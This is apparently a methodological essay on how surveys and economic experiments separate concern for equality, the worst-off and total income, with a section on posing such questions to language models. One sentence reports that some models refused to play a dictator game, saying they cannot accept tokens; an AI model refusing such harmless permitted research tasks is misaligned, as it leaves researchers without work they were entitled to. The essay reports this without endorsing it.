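| 80 and 40 | +20 | +40 | 35% | 35% |
| 70 and 30 | 0 | +40 | 17% | 31% |
| 60 and 60 | +20 | 0 | 73% | 55% |
| 70 and 50 | +20 | +20 | 55% | 45% |

Real respondents would rarely turn down 60 each, so that question mostly tests whether they are paying attention. The choice between 50 each and 70 for Ana with 50 for the other person is more interesting, because Ana gains and nobody loses.

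Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), put a similar choice to 26 people in Berkeley. Each would receive $4 either way and decided whether a stranger received $4 or $7.50. 31% chose $4 for the stranger. This probably overstates how many people dislike gaps as such, since the chooser was the one who would end up behind, and some may just not have wanted a stranger to do better than they did. Nobody chose equality when it would have left both people with nothing; all 36 people given that choice preferred $2 for themselves and $8 for a stranger.

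Charness and Rabin designed 29 games because they thought earlier experiments had confounded people's motives. In the games economists had studied most, any sacrifice that helped someone also reduced inequality. The results therefore fitted theories of inequality aversion, which hold that people dislike differences between their own payment and others', but did little to test those theories against other explanations. When Charness and Rabin let people make a helpful sacrifice that increased inequality, about half of 80 people gave up 6% of their own payment to nearly double a stranger's, even though the two payments had been equal and the sacrifice left them far behind.

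They concluded that most people want more for everyone, with extra weight on whoever has less. In games where only one person made a decision, this theory was consistent with 97% of choices, compared with 75% for inequality aversion. Part of that advantage arose because the theory ruled out one of the two options in only 62 of the 232 choices, but it was right in 87% of those 62. Inequality aversion ruled out an option in 106 choices and was right in only 46% of them.

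With two recipients, however, a linear model can't distinguish concern for the total and the worse-off person from concern for the total and the gap. Call the total *T*, the gap *G* and the smaller share *M*. The larger share is *M* + *G*, so *T* = 2*M* + *G* and *M* = (*T* − *G*)/2. A respondent who follows maximin, with a weight of 0.06 on each dollar of the smaller share and no other concern, therefore makes the same choices as someone who puts 0.03 on the total and 0.03 on the gap. Rosa's weights are likewise equivalent to 0.01 on the total and 0.08 on the smaller share, with no concern for equality. More data can't settle which description is right, because both imply the same choices among all possible divisions between two people.

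Sam is a partial exception. Translated in the same way, his weights are 0.04 on the smaller share and −0.01 on the total, so he would rather Ana got less even when Ben gains nothing. If a respondent regularly prefers 50 and 50 to 70 and 50, a researcher can conclude that the gap itself bothers them. The gap may still bother a respondent who prefers 70 and 50.

Several economists ran into a related problem when they tried to improve the best-known theory of inequality aversion by adding a concern for the total. Engelmann (2012), in *How not to extend models of inequality aversion*, points out that this addition is equivalent to a much simpler change that needs no extra parameter, unless the data include games with different numbers of players. In that case, he argues, the extended theory makes implausible predictions.

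### Adding a third recipient

With three recipients, the total and the gap between the largest and smallest shares no longer determine what the worst-off person gets. Suppose Chloe joins Ana and Ben, and the respondent has two options.

| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Gap | Lowest amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 40 | 150 | 30 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 32 | 152 | 28 | 32 |

Anyone who prefers a larger total and a smaller gap picks 60, 60 and 32, however they weight the two, because it is better on both counts. Someone who follows maximin picks 70, 40 and 40. Measuring inequality by variance instead of the gap gives the same result, since the variance is also lower for 60, 60 and 32.

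Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), used three-person divisions to separate concern for fairness from concern for the total. In their example, one of three people chooses between 8 for each of them and a division of 11, 10 and 9. Choosing the equal division is clear evidence of a taste for equality, because the other division has a larger total and gives everyone more, including the worst-off person and the chooser.

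In their experiment, students in the first weeks of an economics course in Berlin divided real money among three people, including the chooser. In most questions, the chooser's payment was the same in every option. The decision sheet also listed the totals, which reduced the risk of calculation errors. Thirty students answered each of the following questions. Amounts are in German marks, with the chooser's payment in the middle.

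| What the question compares | Largest total | Middle option | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: total, equality and maximin agree | 17, 10, 9 (87%) | 18, 10, 5 (7%) | 19, 10, 1 (7%) |
| Total against both equality and maximin | 21, 12, 3 (40%) | 17, 12, 4 (17%) | 13, 12, 5 (43%) |
| Total against equality alone | 14, 4, 5 (60%) | 11, 4, 6 (7%) | 8, 4, 7 (33%) |

In the last question, the chooser was the worst-off person in every option, so maximin gave no reason to prefer any of them. A majority chose the option with the largest total, though it left them furthest behind. Only three more students chose the option with the smallest total when it also helped the worst-off person, so combining all the questions gives better evidence.

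In Engelmann and Strobel's logit model of students' choices, one more mark for the worst-off person multiplied the odds of choosing an option by 1.49, and one more mark in total multiplied them by 1.11. Reducing the average difference between the chooser and the others by one mark multiplied the odds by 1.007, which is indistinguishable from no effect. When they removed the worst-off person's payment from the model, the multiplier for reducing inequality rose to 1.35 and became highly significant. A researcher who left maximin out of the model would have concluded from the same answers that these students cared a lot about inequality.

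Engelmann and Strobel's design still had a problem of this kind. They wanted to estimate separately how much people mind being behind others and how much they mind being ahead. But with three people, the amount by which others are ahead of the chooser, minus the amount by which others are behind, always equals the group's total payment minus three times the chooser's own payment. They therefore couldn't estimate the effects of all four quantities at once, so they left out the chooser's payment in one version of the analysis and merged the two kinds of inequality in another.

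Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) raised a different objection in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, arguing that the result depended heavily on the participants, who were undergraduates in economics and business. That would limit what we can conclude from the experiment about people in general, but it would not undermine the method.

### Budget lines

A choice between two listed divisions shows only which side of some threshold a respondent is on. A single choice on a budget line can reveal more. The researcher sets what it costs to give each person a dollar, and the respondent picks any division within the budget.

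Suppose the fund holds 60 tokens. A dollar for Ana costs one token and a dollar for Ben costs two, perhaps because his bank charges high fees. If Ana gets *y*₁ dollars and Ben gets *y*₂, the respondent can choose any division for which *y*₁ + 2*y*₂ = 60.

To summarise the answer, economists often use the constant-elasticity welfare function. With equal weights on Ana and Ben, it rates a division as

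*W* = (½*y*₁^ρ + ½*y*₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ describes how readily the respondent gives up equality for a larger total. At ρ = 1, only the total matters. As ρ approaches 0, *W* approaches the square root of *y*₁ × *y*₂, so the respondent ranks divisions by the product of the two amounts. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, *W* approaches the smaller amount, so the respondent ranks divisions by that amount alone, a rule called maximin.

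At the best division, one more token does the same good whether it goes to Ana or Ben. A token gives Ana a dollar but Ben only 50 cents, so *y*₁^(ρ−1) = ½*y*₂^(ρ−1), which rearranges to *y*₁/*y*₂ = 2^(1/(1−ρ)). At ρ = 0 the ratio is 2, and spending all the tokens at that ratio gives Ana $30 and Ben $15. At ρ = 0.5 the ratio is 4, which gives Ana $40 and Ben $10.

| Respondent | Ana gets | Ben gets | Total | Tokens spent on Ben |
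|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| ρ = 0 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Greatest total (ρ = 1) | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

If a dollar costs one token for either person, the 2 in the formula becomes a 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Every respondent with ρ below 1 then picks 30 and 30, and at ρ = 1 all divisions are equally good. A question about how to split a fixed sum therefore can't measure how much equality the respondent would give up for a larger total.

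Comparing the two situations shows the sign of ρ without any estimation. At equal costs these respondents spend 30 tokens on Ben. When giving to him costs twice as much, they spend more on him if ρ is below zero, the same if it is zero, and less if it is above zero. The choice between 50/50 and 80/40 is a much cruder test. A respondent described by this function picks 50/50 only if ρ is below about −2.25, so respondents with ρ at −2 and at 0.9 give the same answer.

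When an answer is close to equality, small changes in it can greatly change the estimate of ρ. A respondent who gives Ana 22 and Ben 19 has a ρ of about −3.7, and one who gives them 20 each has a ρ of minus infinity. Rounding to convenient numbers can easily turn the first answer into the second, so researchers should report the chosen divisions as well as the estimates.

The equal division on a budget line is also always the maximin division, because any move away from it reduces somebody's amount. A choice of 20 and 20 therefore doesn't show whether the respondent wants equality or wants to help the worst-off. The welfare function also can't represent someone like Sam, who would turn down a free gain for Ana. Nor does a low ρ show why the respondent favours equal amounts. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, and thinks wellbeing rises with the logarithm of money, would make the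 choices that give ρ = 0.

In *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016) had 1,002 Americans divide real money between themselves and a stranger along budget lines in an online experiment. Only 85 people divided the money equally whatever the cost, two always chose the greatest total, and 81 kept almost everything. More than four fifths followed none of these rules. Fisman and colleagues estimated ρ for each person and found that it was below zero for 58%.

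People with a higher ρ were less likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012, even after Fisman and colleagues controlled for demographic characteristics and state of residence. This suggests that ρ captures something that matters outside the experiment. Age, income, race and the other characteristics they recorded explained only about 5% of the variation in the estimates of ρ.

### When the respondent gets a share

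Fisman and colleagues used a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has to accept the result. Because participants were dividing money between themselves and another person, the researchers had to estimate a second parameter, the weight each participant put on their own payment.

Suppose that in the example above, Ana takes $40 and leaves Ben $10. She may weigh the two of them equally and have a ρ of 0.5, in which case her choice would reflect concern for the total. But she would make the same choice if she had a ρ of 0 and gave herself twice Ben's weight, because she would then spend two thirds of the tokens on herself. Her choice would then reflect partial selfishness.

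Reversing the costs can separate these explanations. If a dollar for Ana costs two tokens and a dollar for Ben costs one, the Ana who weighs them equally takes $10 and gives Ben $40, while the Ana who favours herself takes $20 and gives Ben $20. Fisman and colleagues could estimate both parameters because each participant faced many different budget lines. But ρ means little for the 16% they classified as selfish, because someone who keeps everything at every price reveals no view about how to divide it.

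The separation also depends on each person putting a fixed weight on their own payoff. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* that this is a strong assumption, because people use inefficiency as an excuse for selfishness. Ana might normally share with Ben, but decide that giving to him is a waste when he would receive less than she gives up. The model would then treat her selfishness as concern for the total, and this error would be largest for the most selfish people.

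Other experiments suggest that the weight people put on their own payoff is unstable. Engelmann and Strobel (2007) review many dictator games in *Preferences over Income Distributions*. In the standard version, people give away about 20% of the money on average. Hiding each person's choice from the experimenter cuts this by about half. When choices were hidden and people had earned the money in a quiz, 92% to 97% gave nothing. In another experiment, fewer people were willing to leave a stranger's money alone than to give the stranger some of their own, although any theory based only on final payments predicts the opposite.

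Engelmann and Strobel conclude that two-person dictator games reveal little about people's motives. Someone who has more than the other person and shares may want equality or want to help the worse-off. Someone who has less and reduces the other's payment may want equality or want to come out ahead. They also describe an experiment that separated the first two motives by letting people throw money away. Of the choices that reduced the other person's payment without benefiting the chooser, 83% increased inequality, so neither a desire for equality nor a desire to help the worse-off could explain them.

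### Impartial spectators

The most direct way to remove self-interest is to pay the chooser the same amount whatever they decide. Charness and Rabin came close to this in two games where a third person divided money between two others without knowing their own fixed payment. Of 24 people, 54% chose to give the two others 750 and 375 rather than 400 each. In the other game, only 18% of 22 people chose 1,200 and nothing rather than 400 each, although the total was even higher.

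The first figure means that roughly half would let one person lose 25 so that another could gain 350. This trade widens the gap by about 1.15 for each 1 it adds to the total, so Rosa, who tolerates up to 1.25, would only just accept it, and Sam would refuse. Both would refuse the trade in the second game, which widens the gap by 3 for each 1 added. If the two groups were alike, roughly a third would accept the first trade but not the second, though the samples are too small for a precise figure.

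Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), ran a much larger experiment with 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Each spectator decided how to pay two online workers, one of whom started with $6 and the other with nothing. Almås and colleagues randomly assigned each spectator to one of three versions. In the luck version, a lottery had decided who got the $6, and spectators could move any whole number of dollars. In the merit version, the more productive worker had received the $6. In the efficiency version, a lottery had again decided who got the $6, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the loser gained. The spectator could pay the winner and loser $6 and $0, $4 and $1, $2 and $2, or $0 and $3, respectively.

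| Version | Americans who equalised | Norwegians who equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, free to redistribute | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Merit, free to redistribute | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Luck, costly to redistribute | 58.1% | 76.0% |

In the costly version, equalising destroyed a third of the money, but it was about as popular as when it was free. The source of the inequality affected people's choices far more than the cost did. Almås and colleagues concluded that people give much more weight to fairness than to the total.

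Almås and colleagues relied on a simple model in which the share a spectator gives the loser equals the share the spectator considers fair, minus the ratio of the cost of redistribution to the weight the spectator puts on fairness. Under this model, comparing the luck and efficiency versions isolates concern for the total only if the cost doesn't change what the spectator considers fair. The researchers state this assumption explicitly. A spectator who thinks it unfair to take $4 from one worker so that another can have $2 would violate it.

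The design may also have hidden some concern for the total. About 29% of Americans left everything with the lottery winner even when redistribution was free, so a cost could hardly make them redistribute less. In the costly version, the options were too far apart to detect a weak concern for the total. On the researchers' model, a spectator who thinks half is fair will switch from $2 each to $4 for the winner and $1 (a fifth of the money) for the loser only if concern for the total pulls the share they prefer for the loser below 35%.

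The choice between $2 each and a split of $4 and $1 separates respondents with ρ below zero from those with ρ above zero, because 2 × 2 and 4 × 1 are equal. In the costly version, 58% of Americans equalised, which is almost identical to the share with ρ below zero in Fisman and colleagues' experiment. This may be partly a coincidence, since some spectators who left the winner with more probably thought the winner was entitled to it. As on a budget line, the equal split is also the maximin option, so the experiment cannot separate maximin from equality.

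Preuss and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell, who also decided whether to redistribute money between pairs of workers, one starting with $6 and the other with nothing. In the costly version, taking $1 from the winner gave the loser 50 cents. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the difference between their payments divided by the sum. On the students' first decisions, the cost raised the Gini by 0.21, compared with 0.01 among the Americans in Almås and colleagues' study. Among undergraduate business students, the cost raised it by 0.20.

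The Gini can rise here even if no spectator thinks about the total. A spectator who takes $3 from the winner in both versions leaves the two people with $3 each when redistribution is free, but with $3 and $1.50 when it is costly, which raises the Gini from 0 to 0.33. Preuss and colleagues report that their results also hold for the share of earnings redistributed, net of the cost, so this mechanical increase is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Their menu also had finer steps than Almås and colleagues' menu, which made small adjustments possible. But when they reanalysed Almås and colleagues' data, Americans with household incomes above $100,000, who had used the coarser menu, responded to the cost almost as strongly as the MBA students (0.17). The difference between groups therefore seems real and supports Fehr and colleagues' suspicion about experiments on economics and business students.

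The free version was essential to both experiments. Many of the MBA students let the lottery winner keep more than half even when sharing cost nothing. Without that comparison, a researcher would have taken the same choice in the costly version as a sign of concern for the total.

Spectators paid a fixed amount have no financial stake in the division, but their answers can still depend on how the choice is presented. Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, asked 206 spectators how much of a lottery winner's 400 points to transfer to the loser. Of those who just typed a number, 12% transferred nothing, but 38% declined to redistribute when a first screen asked whether they wanted to, although both versions allowed the same divisions. The share who preferred an equal division also fell, from 42% to 31%. They suggest several explanations, including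 that the extra screen made spectators think the researchers considered it proper not to interfere.

### Questions for a model that receives no payment

The algebra in this section applies unchanged to language models because it concerns the questions, not the respondent. If a set of questions can't distinguish Rosa from Sam, it also can't distinguish two models that have the same distributive weights as Rosa and Sam.

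The weight on oneself is harder to interpret for a model than for a person. A person who gives money away in a dictator game has less to spend afterwards, but a model has nothing to lose, and its "own" share belongs to a character that the prompt describes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, 25 budget lines on which to divide points between themselves and another player, with a hypothetical reward. The models' choices were about as consistent as people's or more so. Giving the models personas, such as an occupation, significantly changed their choices in related games but did not affect their consistency on the budget lines. A model can therefore play a selfish or a generous character consistently, so consistent choices are not evidence that the model has a degree of selfishness of its own.

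Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, treat this flexibility as an advantage because they want models to imitate people in experiments. They recommend choosing instructions, such as "You are self-interested but fair", that make the model's answers resemble human data. The same flexibility is a reason to avoid dictator games when measuring a model's own stated distributive value. Some models have also refused to play, saying they cannot accept tokens as payment.

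A spectator question avoids these problems. If the model divides money between Ana and Ben and receives none, the researcher can set equal weights in the welfare function and estimate ρ alone. The researcher should still check that the model weights the two equally, because it might favour the first name in the prompt. If it gives Ana 30 and Ben 15 when giving to Ben costs more, it should give Ana 15 and Ben 30 when the costs are reversed. The researcher should also measure inequality among the recipients, because standard theories of inequality aversion use differences from the chooser's own payment, which a model doesn't have.

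Human spectators in the experiments above knew that their decisions could affect what real workers earned, whereas models usually answer hypothetical questions. Limited evidence suggests that this difference affects people's answers. Charness and Rabin also asked students in Barcelona how they would behave in hypothetical games, and some of the answers showed more aversion to inequality than people's choices in the same kinds of games played for money. Comparing a model's hypothetical answers with people's decisions about real money could therefore make the model look more egalitarian than people, or less, for reasons unrelated to its values. Human respondents who answer the same hypothetical questions are a better comparison group.

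Logit models also need some adjustment. They estimate weights from how often a respondent chooses each option, but a language model may give the same answer every time. If it always picks 50 and 50, the log-odds of choosing the other option could be −5 or −50, so the researcher can't estimate the size of the weights. The researcher can still estimate their ratio by keeping Ben at $40 and gradually raising Ana's amount until the language model stops preferring 50 and 50.

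A model that considers only the total will switch once Ana gets more than $60. A model with weights in the same proportion as Rosa's will switch above $140, where the extra $80 in total balances the $100 gap. A model with Sam's proportions and a model that follows maximin will never switch, however much Ana gets. To tell these two apart, the researcher can offer a choice between $50 each and a split of $70 and $50, and tell the model it may call them equally good. The model with Sam's proportions will prefer $50 each, while the maximin model should be indifferent because it considers only the worse-off person.

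## Separating fairness from beliefs about feasibility and work incentives

In the previous section's questions, the respondent knew exactly what each person would receive. Many questionnaires instead ask questions such as "Should surgeons earn more than cleaners?", which leave respondents to supply the facts themselves. Someone who answers yes may think surgeons deserve more for their work. But they may only expect that surgeons would quit if they earned no more than cleaners, or doubt that any country could sustain equal pay. Even a committed egalitarian might say yes if they see higher pay as compensation for years of training and night shifts.

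The researcher can write a separate item for each reading.

| What a yes may express | Item that asks about it directly |
|---|---|
| Desert | Suppose surgeons would work just as well on a cleaner's pay, and that their training and hours were no harder than a cleaner's. Would it be fairer to pay them more, or the same? |
| Compensation for a burden | Suppose surgeons would work just as well on a cleaner's pay, but their training and hours are much harder. Would it be fairer to pay them more, or the same? |
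| Forecast about incentives | If the two jobs paid the same, how many of every 100 surgeons would leave within five years? |
| Feasibility belief | If a country introduced equal pay for the two jobs, how likely is it that the rule would still be in force after 20 years? |

The two forecasts should not count toward a fairness score, because a respondent who expects most surgeons to leave may be as egalitarian as one who expects them to stay. But they help interpret the original answer. If a respondent said yes, expects mass resignations, and would pay both jobs the same if nobody resigned, the yes was probably based on incentives.

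### Can incentive pay be necessary without being just?

In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), the philosopher G. A. Cohen examined the case for Britain's cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Its defenders could argue that inequality is justified when it makes the worst-off better off, that talented people work harder at the lower rate, and that the worst-off gain as a result. Cohen accepted for the sake of argument that the lower rate has these effects, but argued that the talented rich make this true themselves by choosing to work less when the tax is higher.

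He compared them to a kidnapper who tells parents that paying is the only way to get their child back. The parents have a good reason to pay, but the kidnapper can't use that reason to justify himself, because he made the payment necessary. Poor people may likewise have a good reason to accept the inequality, but the rich still owe them a justification for insisting on it. *justice for we but not for me* (2009), a post on Crooked Timber, similarly argues that a general policy of paying ransoms may be prudent, but nobody has to call the payments just.

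On Cohen's assumptions, the badly off do best if talented people work hard and pay the high tax, less well if talented people work hard but pay the low tax, and worst if they pay the high tax but work less. The question below applies this to a surgeon and a cleaner whose jobs are equally tiring, using invented figures.

| Arrangement | Surgeon | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, and the surgeon works full hours | $60,000 | $60,000 |
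| Higher pay for the surgeon, who works full hours | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Equal pay, and the surgeon cuts her hours | $35,000 | $35,000 |

If the questionnaire offers only the last two rows, a respondent who follows maximin picks higher pay for the surgeon, as would someone who thinks the surgeon deserves it. With all three rows, the maximin respondent ranks $60,000 each first and the unequal division second. Someone who thinks the surgeon deserves twice the cleaner's pay ranks the unequal division first, and a strict egalitarian ranks it last. Concern for total wellbeing can produce the same ranking as maximin, so the researcher still needs questions that vary the total and the gap independently.

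Cohen made an exception for jobs that impose a special burden. If overworked surgeons would be miserable without high pay, he thought the extra money restored equality, much as in Bertram's example of the harder job. He thought such cases were uncommon among the well paid. He also accepted that people may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, and argued only that this could not justify the extremes of wealth and poverty in the Britain of his day. He acknowledged that this argument does not defeat a Rawlsian defence of the smaller inequalities that Rawls's principles would allow.

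Rawlsians reply that the difference principle applies to institutions such as the tax system, not to individuals' choices about how many hours to work. Legislators have to take people's likely responses as given. If no acceptable law would get the surgeon to work full hours for $60,000, a law that leads to $80,000 and $40,000 may be fully just. Cohen thought such a law might be the best available and still fall short of justice. In *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), another Crooked Timber contributor recalls that Cohen agreed when they called the difference principle "merely a compromise with injustice that we sometimes have to make".

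### Whether basic principles rest on facts

Cohen later defended the more general claim that a principle can depend on a fact only through a more basic principle that depends on no fact. *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* quotes this claim from his 2008 book. The argument has three premises. First, whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does (*Cohen on facts and principles*, 2003). Second, this explanation involves a more basic principle, which a person would still hold if the fact turned out to be false. Third, the chain of explanations has to end somewhere.

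Suppose a respondent says that surgeons should earn more because they would otherwise quit. When asked why that matters, she says that poor patients would go untreated, and when asked again, that the worst-off should have as much as possible. She would hold that last view whatever surgeons did. According to *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009), Cohen applied his claim to anyone who clearly understands what their principles are and why they hold them. Survey respondents may not, and it is even less clear that a language model does. But a researcher can still trace the reasons behind an answer by setting aside each fact the respondent cites and asking the question again.

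Several philosophers deny that Cohen's thesis does much damage to Rawls's theory. Rawls was a constructivist: he justified principles by showing that people would choose them under fair conditions. Ronzoni and Valentini (2008), in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, argue that Cohen's thesis belongs to a different area of ethical theory from the one constructivists address, and so cannot refute them. A constructivist can accept that principles ultimately rest on something independent of the facts, as long as it is a method for choosing principles and not a rule for dividing goods. *How Insensitive* objects that any principle supported by a fact can be given a fact-free version, "if this fact holds, then this principle applies", but that this version is trivial and explains nothing.

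Pogge (2008), in *COHEN TO THE RESCUE!*, distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold for the principle to apply. The first kind is common in questionnaires. A need principle mentions illness, so a respondent who holds it should change her answer when the researcher changes the scenario so that one recipient is ill. Facts about incentives usually play a different role, because they determine which divisions are available. A respondent who learns that surgeons would quit under a pay rule can change her mind about the rule without changing how she ranks the resulting divisions.

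Researchers can measure stated values without settling this dispute by asking respondents to rank final divisions first, and asking about pay rules separately. On Cohen's view, an answer about what is fairest should not change when only the incentives change, so any change points to a confound. On the Rawlsian view, the answer may legitimately change, because which rules are just depends partly on how people respond to them. But a maximin respondent ranks the final divisions in the table's three rows in the same order on either view.

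### Fairest, best overall and what should be done

The question "Which division is fairest?" is about fairness alone. The answer to "Which is best overall?" depends on how the respondent weighs fairness against everything else, including the total. The answer to "What should the government do?" also depends on the respondent's views about feasibility, side effects and whether the government is the right body to act. A respondent could consistently answer that equal pay is fairest, that higher pay for surgeons is best overall, and that the government should leave salaries to hospitals.

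People can answer questions about fairness differently from questions about government action. In two experiments, *Judgments of Economic Fairness Are Based More on Perceived Economic Mobility* gave people varying information about inequality and social mobility in the United States. Both kinds of information changed how fair they thought the economy was, and the information about mobility generally had the larger effect. But their views on whether the government should reduce inequality or increase mobility hardly changed. A researcher who had asked only about government action would have concluded that the information made little difference.

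Ordóñez and Mellers, in *Trade-offs in fairness and preference judgments*, asked people how fair various imaginary societies were and which they would prefer to live in. Most rated societies that rewarded hard work as fair, but preferred to live in those with a high minimum income. The second question brings in self-interest, and people who described themselves as having low socioeconomic status were especially likely to show this pattern. A language model has no such self-interest, so its answer about where it would "prefer to live" is hard to interpret.

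### Hypothetical societies

Researchers who ask about an imaginary society can specify the facts that people would otherwise disagree about. *Disentangling Reasons and Rationalizations* (Mitchell and Tetlock, 2009) describes earlier work in which liberals and conservatives divided aid differently in a mock exercise because they disagreed about why people end up on public assistance. A researcher who ignored this would mistake a disagreement about facts for one about values.

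In 1993, Mitchell, Tetlock and two colleagues described three societies in which the correlation between effort and income was 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Each participant judged one society as an outside observer. They saw pairs of possible income distributions for that society, which varied in average income and inequality, and chose the fairer of each pair. The researchers compared the participants' rankings with those that equality, maximin, the greatest total and a compromise theory would produce. Under the compromise, the government guarantees a minimum and effort earns rewards above it.

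When income followed effort closely, liberals and conservatives both accepted considerable inequality, though neither liked distributions that left people below the poverty line. In the other two societies, a majority of both groups favoured maximin. They disagreed most when the correlation between effort and income was 0.5, where liberals leaned towards equality and conservatives towards a higher average. Participants consistently said this society was most like the United States. Mitchell and Tetlock suggest that political disagreement about justice may come from different beliefs about how society rewards people as often as from different values.

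These results may not be due to desert alone, because the correlation may also have changed participants' beliefs about incentives. If effort has little effect on income, redistribution can't discourage much effort, but it might when the correlation is 0.9. The researchers stated the average income of every distribution, so the figures should already have included any loss of output. That removes the problem only if participants believed the figures, so there is good reason to vary the effect on output separately.

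A second study, *Experiments Behind the Veil* (2003), asked some participants to judge each distribution as a society's possible starting point and others to judge it as the result of taking income from one group and giving it to another. Participants tolerated more inequality when effort and income were more strongly linked, particularly if they were judging redistribution. Mitchell and Tetlock report that, in the societies where this correlation was 0.5 or 0.9, participants thought redistribution significantly less fair than an identical distribution presented as a starting point. Conservatives also minded waste in the transfer process more than liberals did when the recipients were deserving. A questionnaire should therefore specify who has what at the outset, because "divide this income" and "change this division" can get different answers even when the final amounts are the same.

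The 1993 study did not separate equality from maximin very well. Michelbach and colleagues (2003) refined the design and found that people tended to use several principles at once. A considerable minority ranked distributions in the order maximin prescribes.

Mitchell and Tetlock point out that we learn more about real judgements from a case about an ordinary workplace than from one about an invented society, but that participants may find it harder to accept facts that contradict their experience. A language model may have the same difficulty, since its training data contain a great deal about what surgeons earn and why.

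### Groups that chose a principle and then worked under it

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) had groups of five students agree on a principle for distributing income before any of them knew their own income. The instructions described four principles: maximizing the lowest income (maximin), maximizing the average, maximizing the average with a guaranteed floor, and maximizing the average with a limit on the range between richest and poorest. Students could propose others. A practice question offered the four distributions below.

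| Incomes from highest to lowest class, in thousands of dollars | Average if the classes are equal in size | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|
| 32, 27, 24, 13, 12 | 21.6 | Highest average |
| 28, 22, 20, 17, 13 | 20.0 | Highest average with a range of at most 15 |
| 31, 24, 21, 16, 14 | 21.2 | Highest average with a floor of 14 |
| 21, 20, 19, 16, 15 | 18.2 | Highest lowest income |

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, one chose maximin and ten chose the highest average. About 78% chose the highest average with a floor, which was the most common choice at all four universities, in Canada, the United States and Poland. Groups in North America set the floor at about $10,000 to $11,000 on average, close to the poverty line, and Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000.

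In the practice question, maximin gave the lowest class $1,000 more than a floor of $14,000 did, but cut the average by $3,000. The near-total rejection of maximin therefore can't show whether students would have accepted it if it had reduced the average by less. Mitchell and Tetlock suggest another explanation for the contrast with their own findings, that these groups may have assumed that income follows effort.

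The transcripts give some support to this. Many groups worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work, but only 18 of the 81 groups later did any work. In the rest, a random draw determined each student's pay, so a higher floor could not have reduced anyone's effort. Some of the remarks may come from the 18 working groups, but it seems likely that many students were thinking about real economies rather than the experiment. Researchers therefore can't assume that respondents will ignore incentives when a question doesn't mention them.

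Students also had money at stake, and a floor insures anyone who might draw the lowest income. One said the aim was to "get out of here with as much money as possible". The experiment therefore measured a mixture of prudence and fairness, although Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that uncertainty about one's own income makes people reason impartially.

The groups that worked provide a rare test of people's forecasts about redistribution. Students earned money by correcting spelling errors in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. After each of three rounds, the experimenters applied the group's principle, usually by taxing those who had earned more than the floor to help those who had earned less. In another ten groups, the experimenters imposed a floor without discussion or a vote.

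| Average number of errors corrected | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Net taxpayers, group chose the principle | 7.51 | 8.32 |
| Net recipients, group chose the principle | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Net taxpayers, experimenters imposed the floor | 7.52 | 8.17 |
| Net recipients, experimenters imposed the floor | 3.20 | 3.05 |

The students receiving transfers kept working, and where the group had chosen the principle, they corrected almost 50% more errors by the end. Support barely changed once students knew who was paying. Of 105 students, 68 ranked the floor principle first before the work and 66 afterwards. Someone who rejects a guaranteed minimum because people would stop working or turn against it is making two predictions, and both were wrong in this small setting.

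The results are weaker evidence about real economies. Three short rounds can't show what people would do over years, and practice may explain some of the improvement. More importantly, the experimenters compared chosen redistribution only with imposed redistribution, so output might have been higher still without taxes.

### Varying four facts at once

In a factorial vignette study, the researcher varies several facts of a case independently and estimates the effect of each. Sociologists such as Guillermina Jasso have long used them to study judgements about fair pay. The method suits language models because a model can answer every version in a separate conversation and so can't adjust one answer to match another.

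In one small design, Lio and Tam make nets on an island, and the islanders are choosing between two pay rules. One rule pays Lio 80 shells a month and Tam 40, and the other pays them equally. Each vignette uses one version of each fact in the table.

| Fact | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the inequality | They make equally many nets, and a lottery gave Lio the higher pay | Lio makes two thirds of the nets |
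| Effect of equal pay on output | None, so each gets 60 | Both work less, so each gets 50 |
| Feasibility of equal pay | It can last as long as the islanders want | It will last a year, and then pay will return to 80 and 40 |
| Need | Each needs 30 a month | Lio needs 30, and Tam needs 45 for medicine |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 vignettes, and each version of a fact appears in eight of them. Because the other facts are balanced across the two sets of eight, the researcher can estimate a fact's average effect by subtracting the share of equal-pay choices in one set from the share in the other. The design should also swap the names Lio and Tam in half the runs.

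Suppose a model answers all 16 vignettes twice, once to say which rule is fairest and once to say which rule the islanders should adopt. The invented results below show how many times out of eight the model chose equal pay under the first and second versions of each fact.

| Fact | Fairest | Should adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Source: lottery, then more nets | 8, then 4 | 4, then 2 |
| Output: unchanged, then lower | 6, then 6 | 6, then 0 |
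| Feasibility: lasting, then one year | 6, then 6 | 3, then 3 |
| Need: equal, then greater for Tam | 4, then 8 | 2, then 4 |

This model's judgements of fairness depend on work and need, not on output, but its judgements of what the islanders should do depend on output more than on anything else. If the researcher had asked only what the islanders should do, the model's stated values would have appeared to be mainly about total output.

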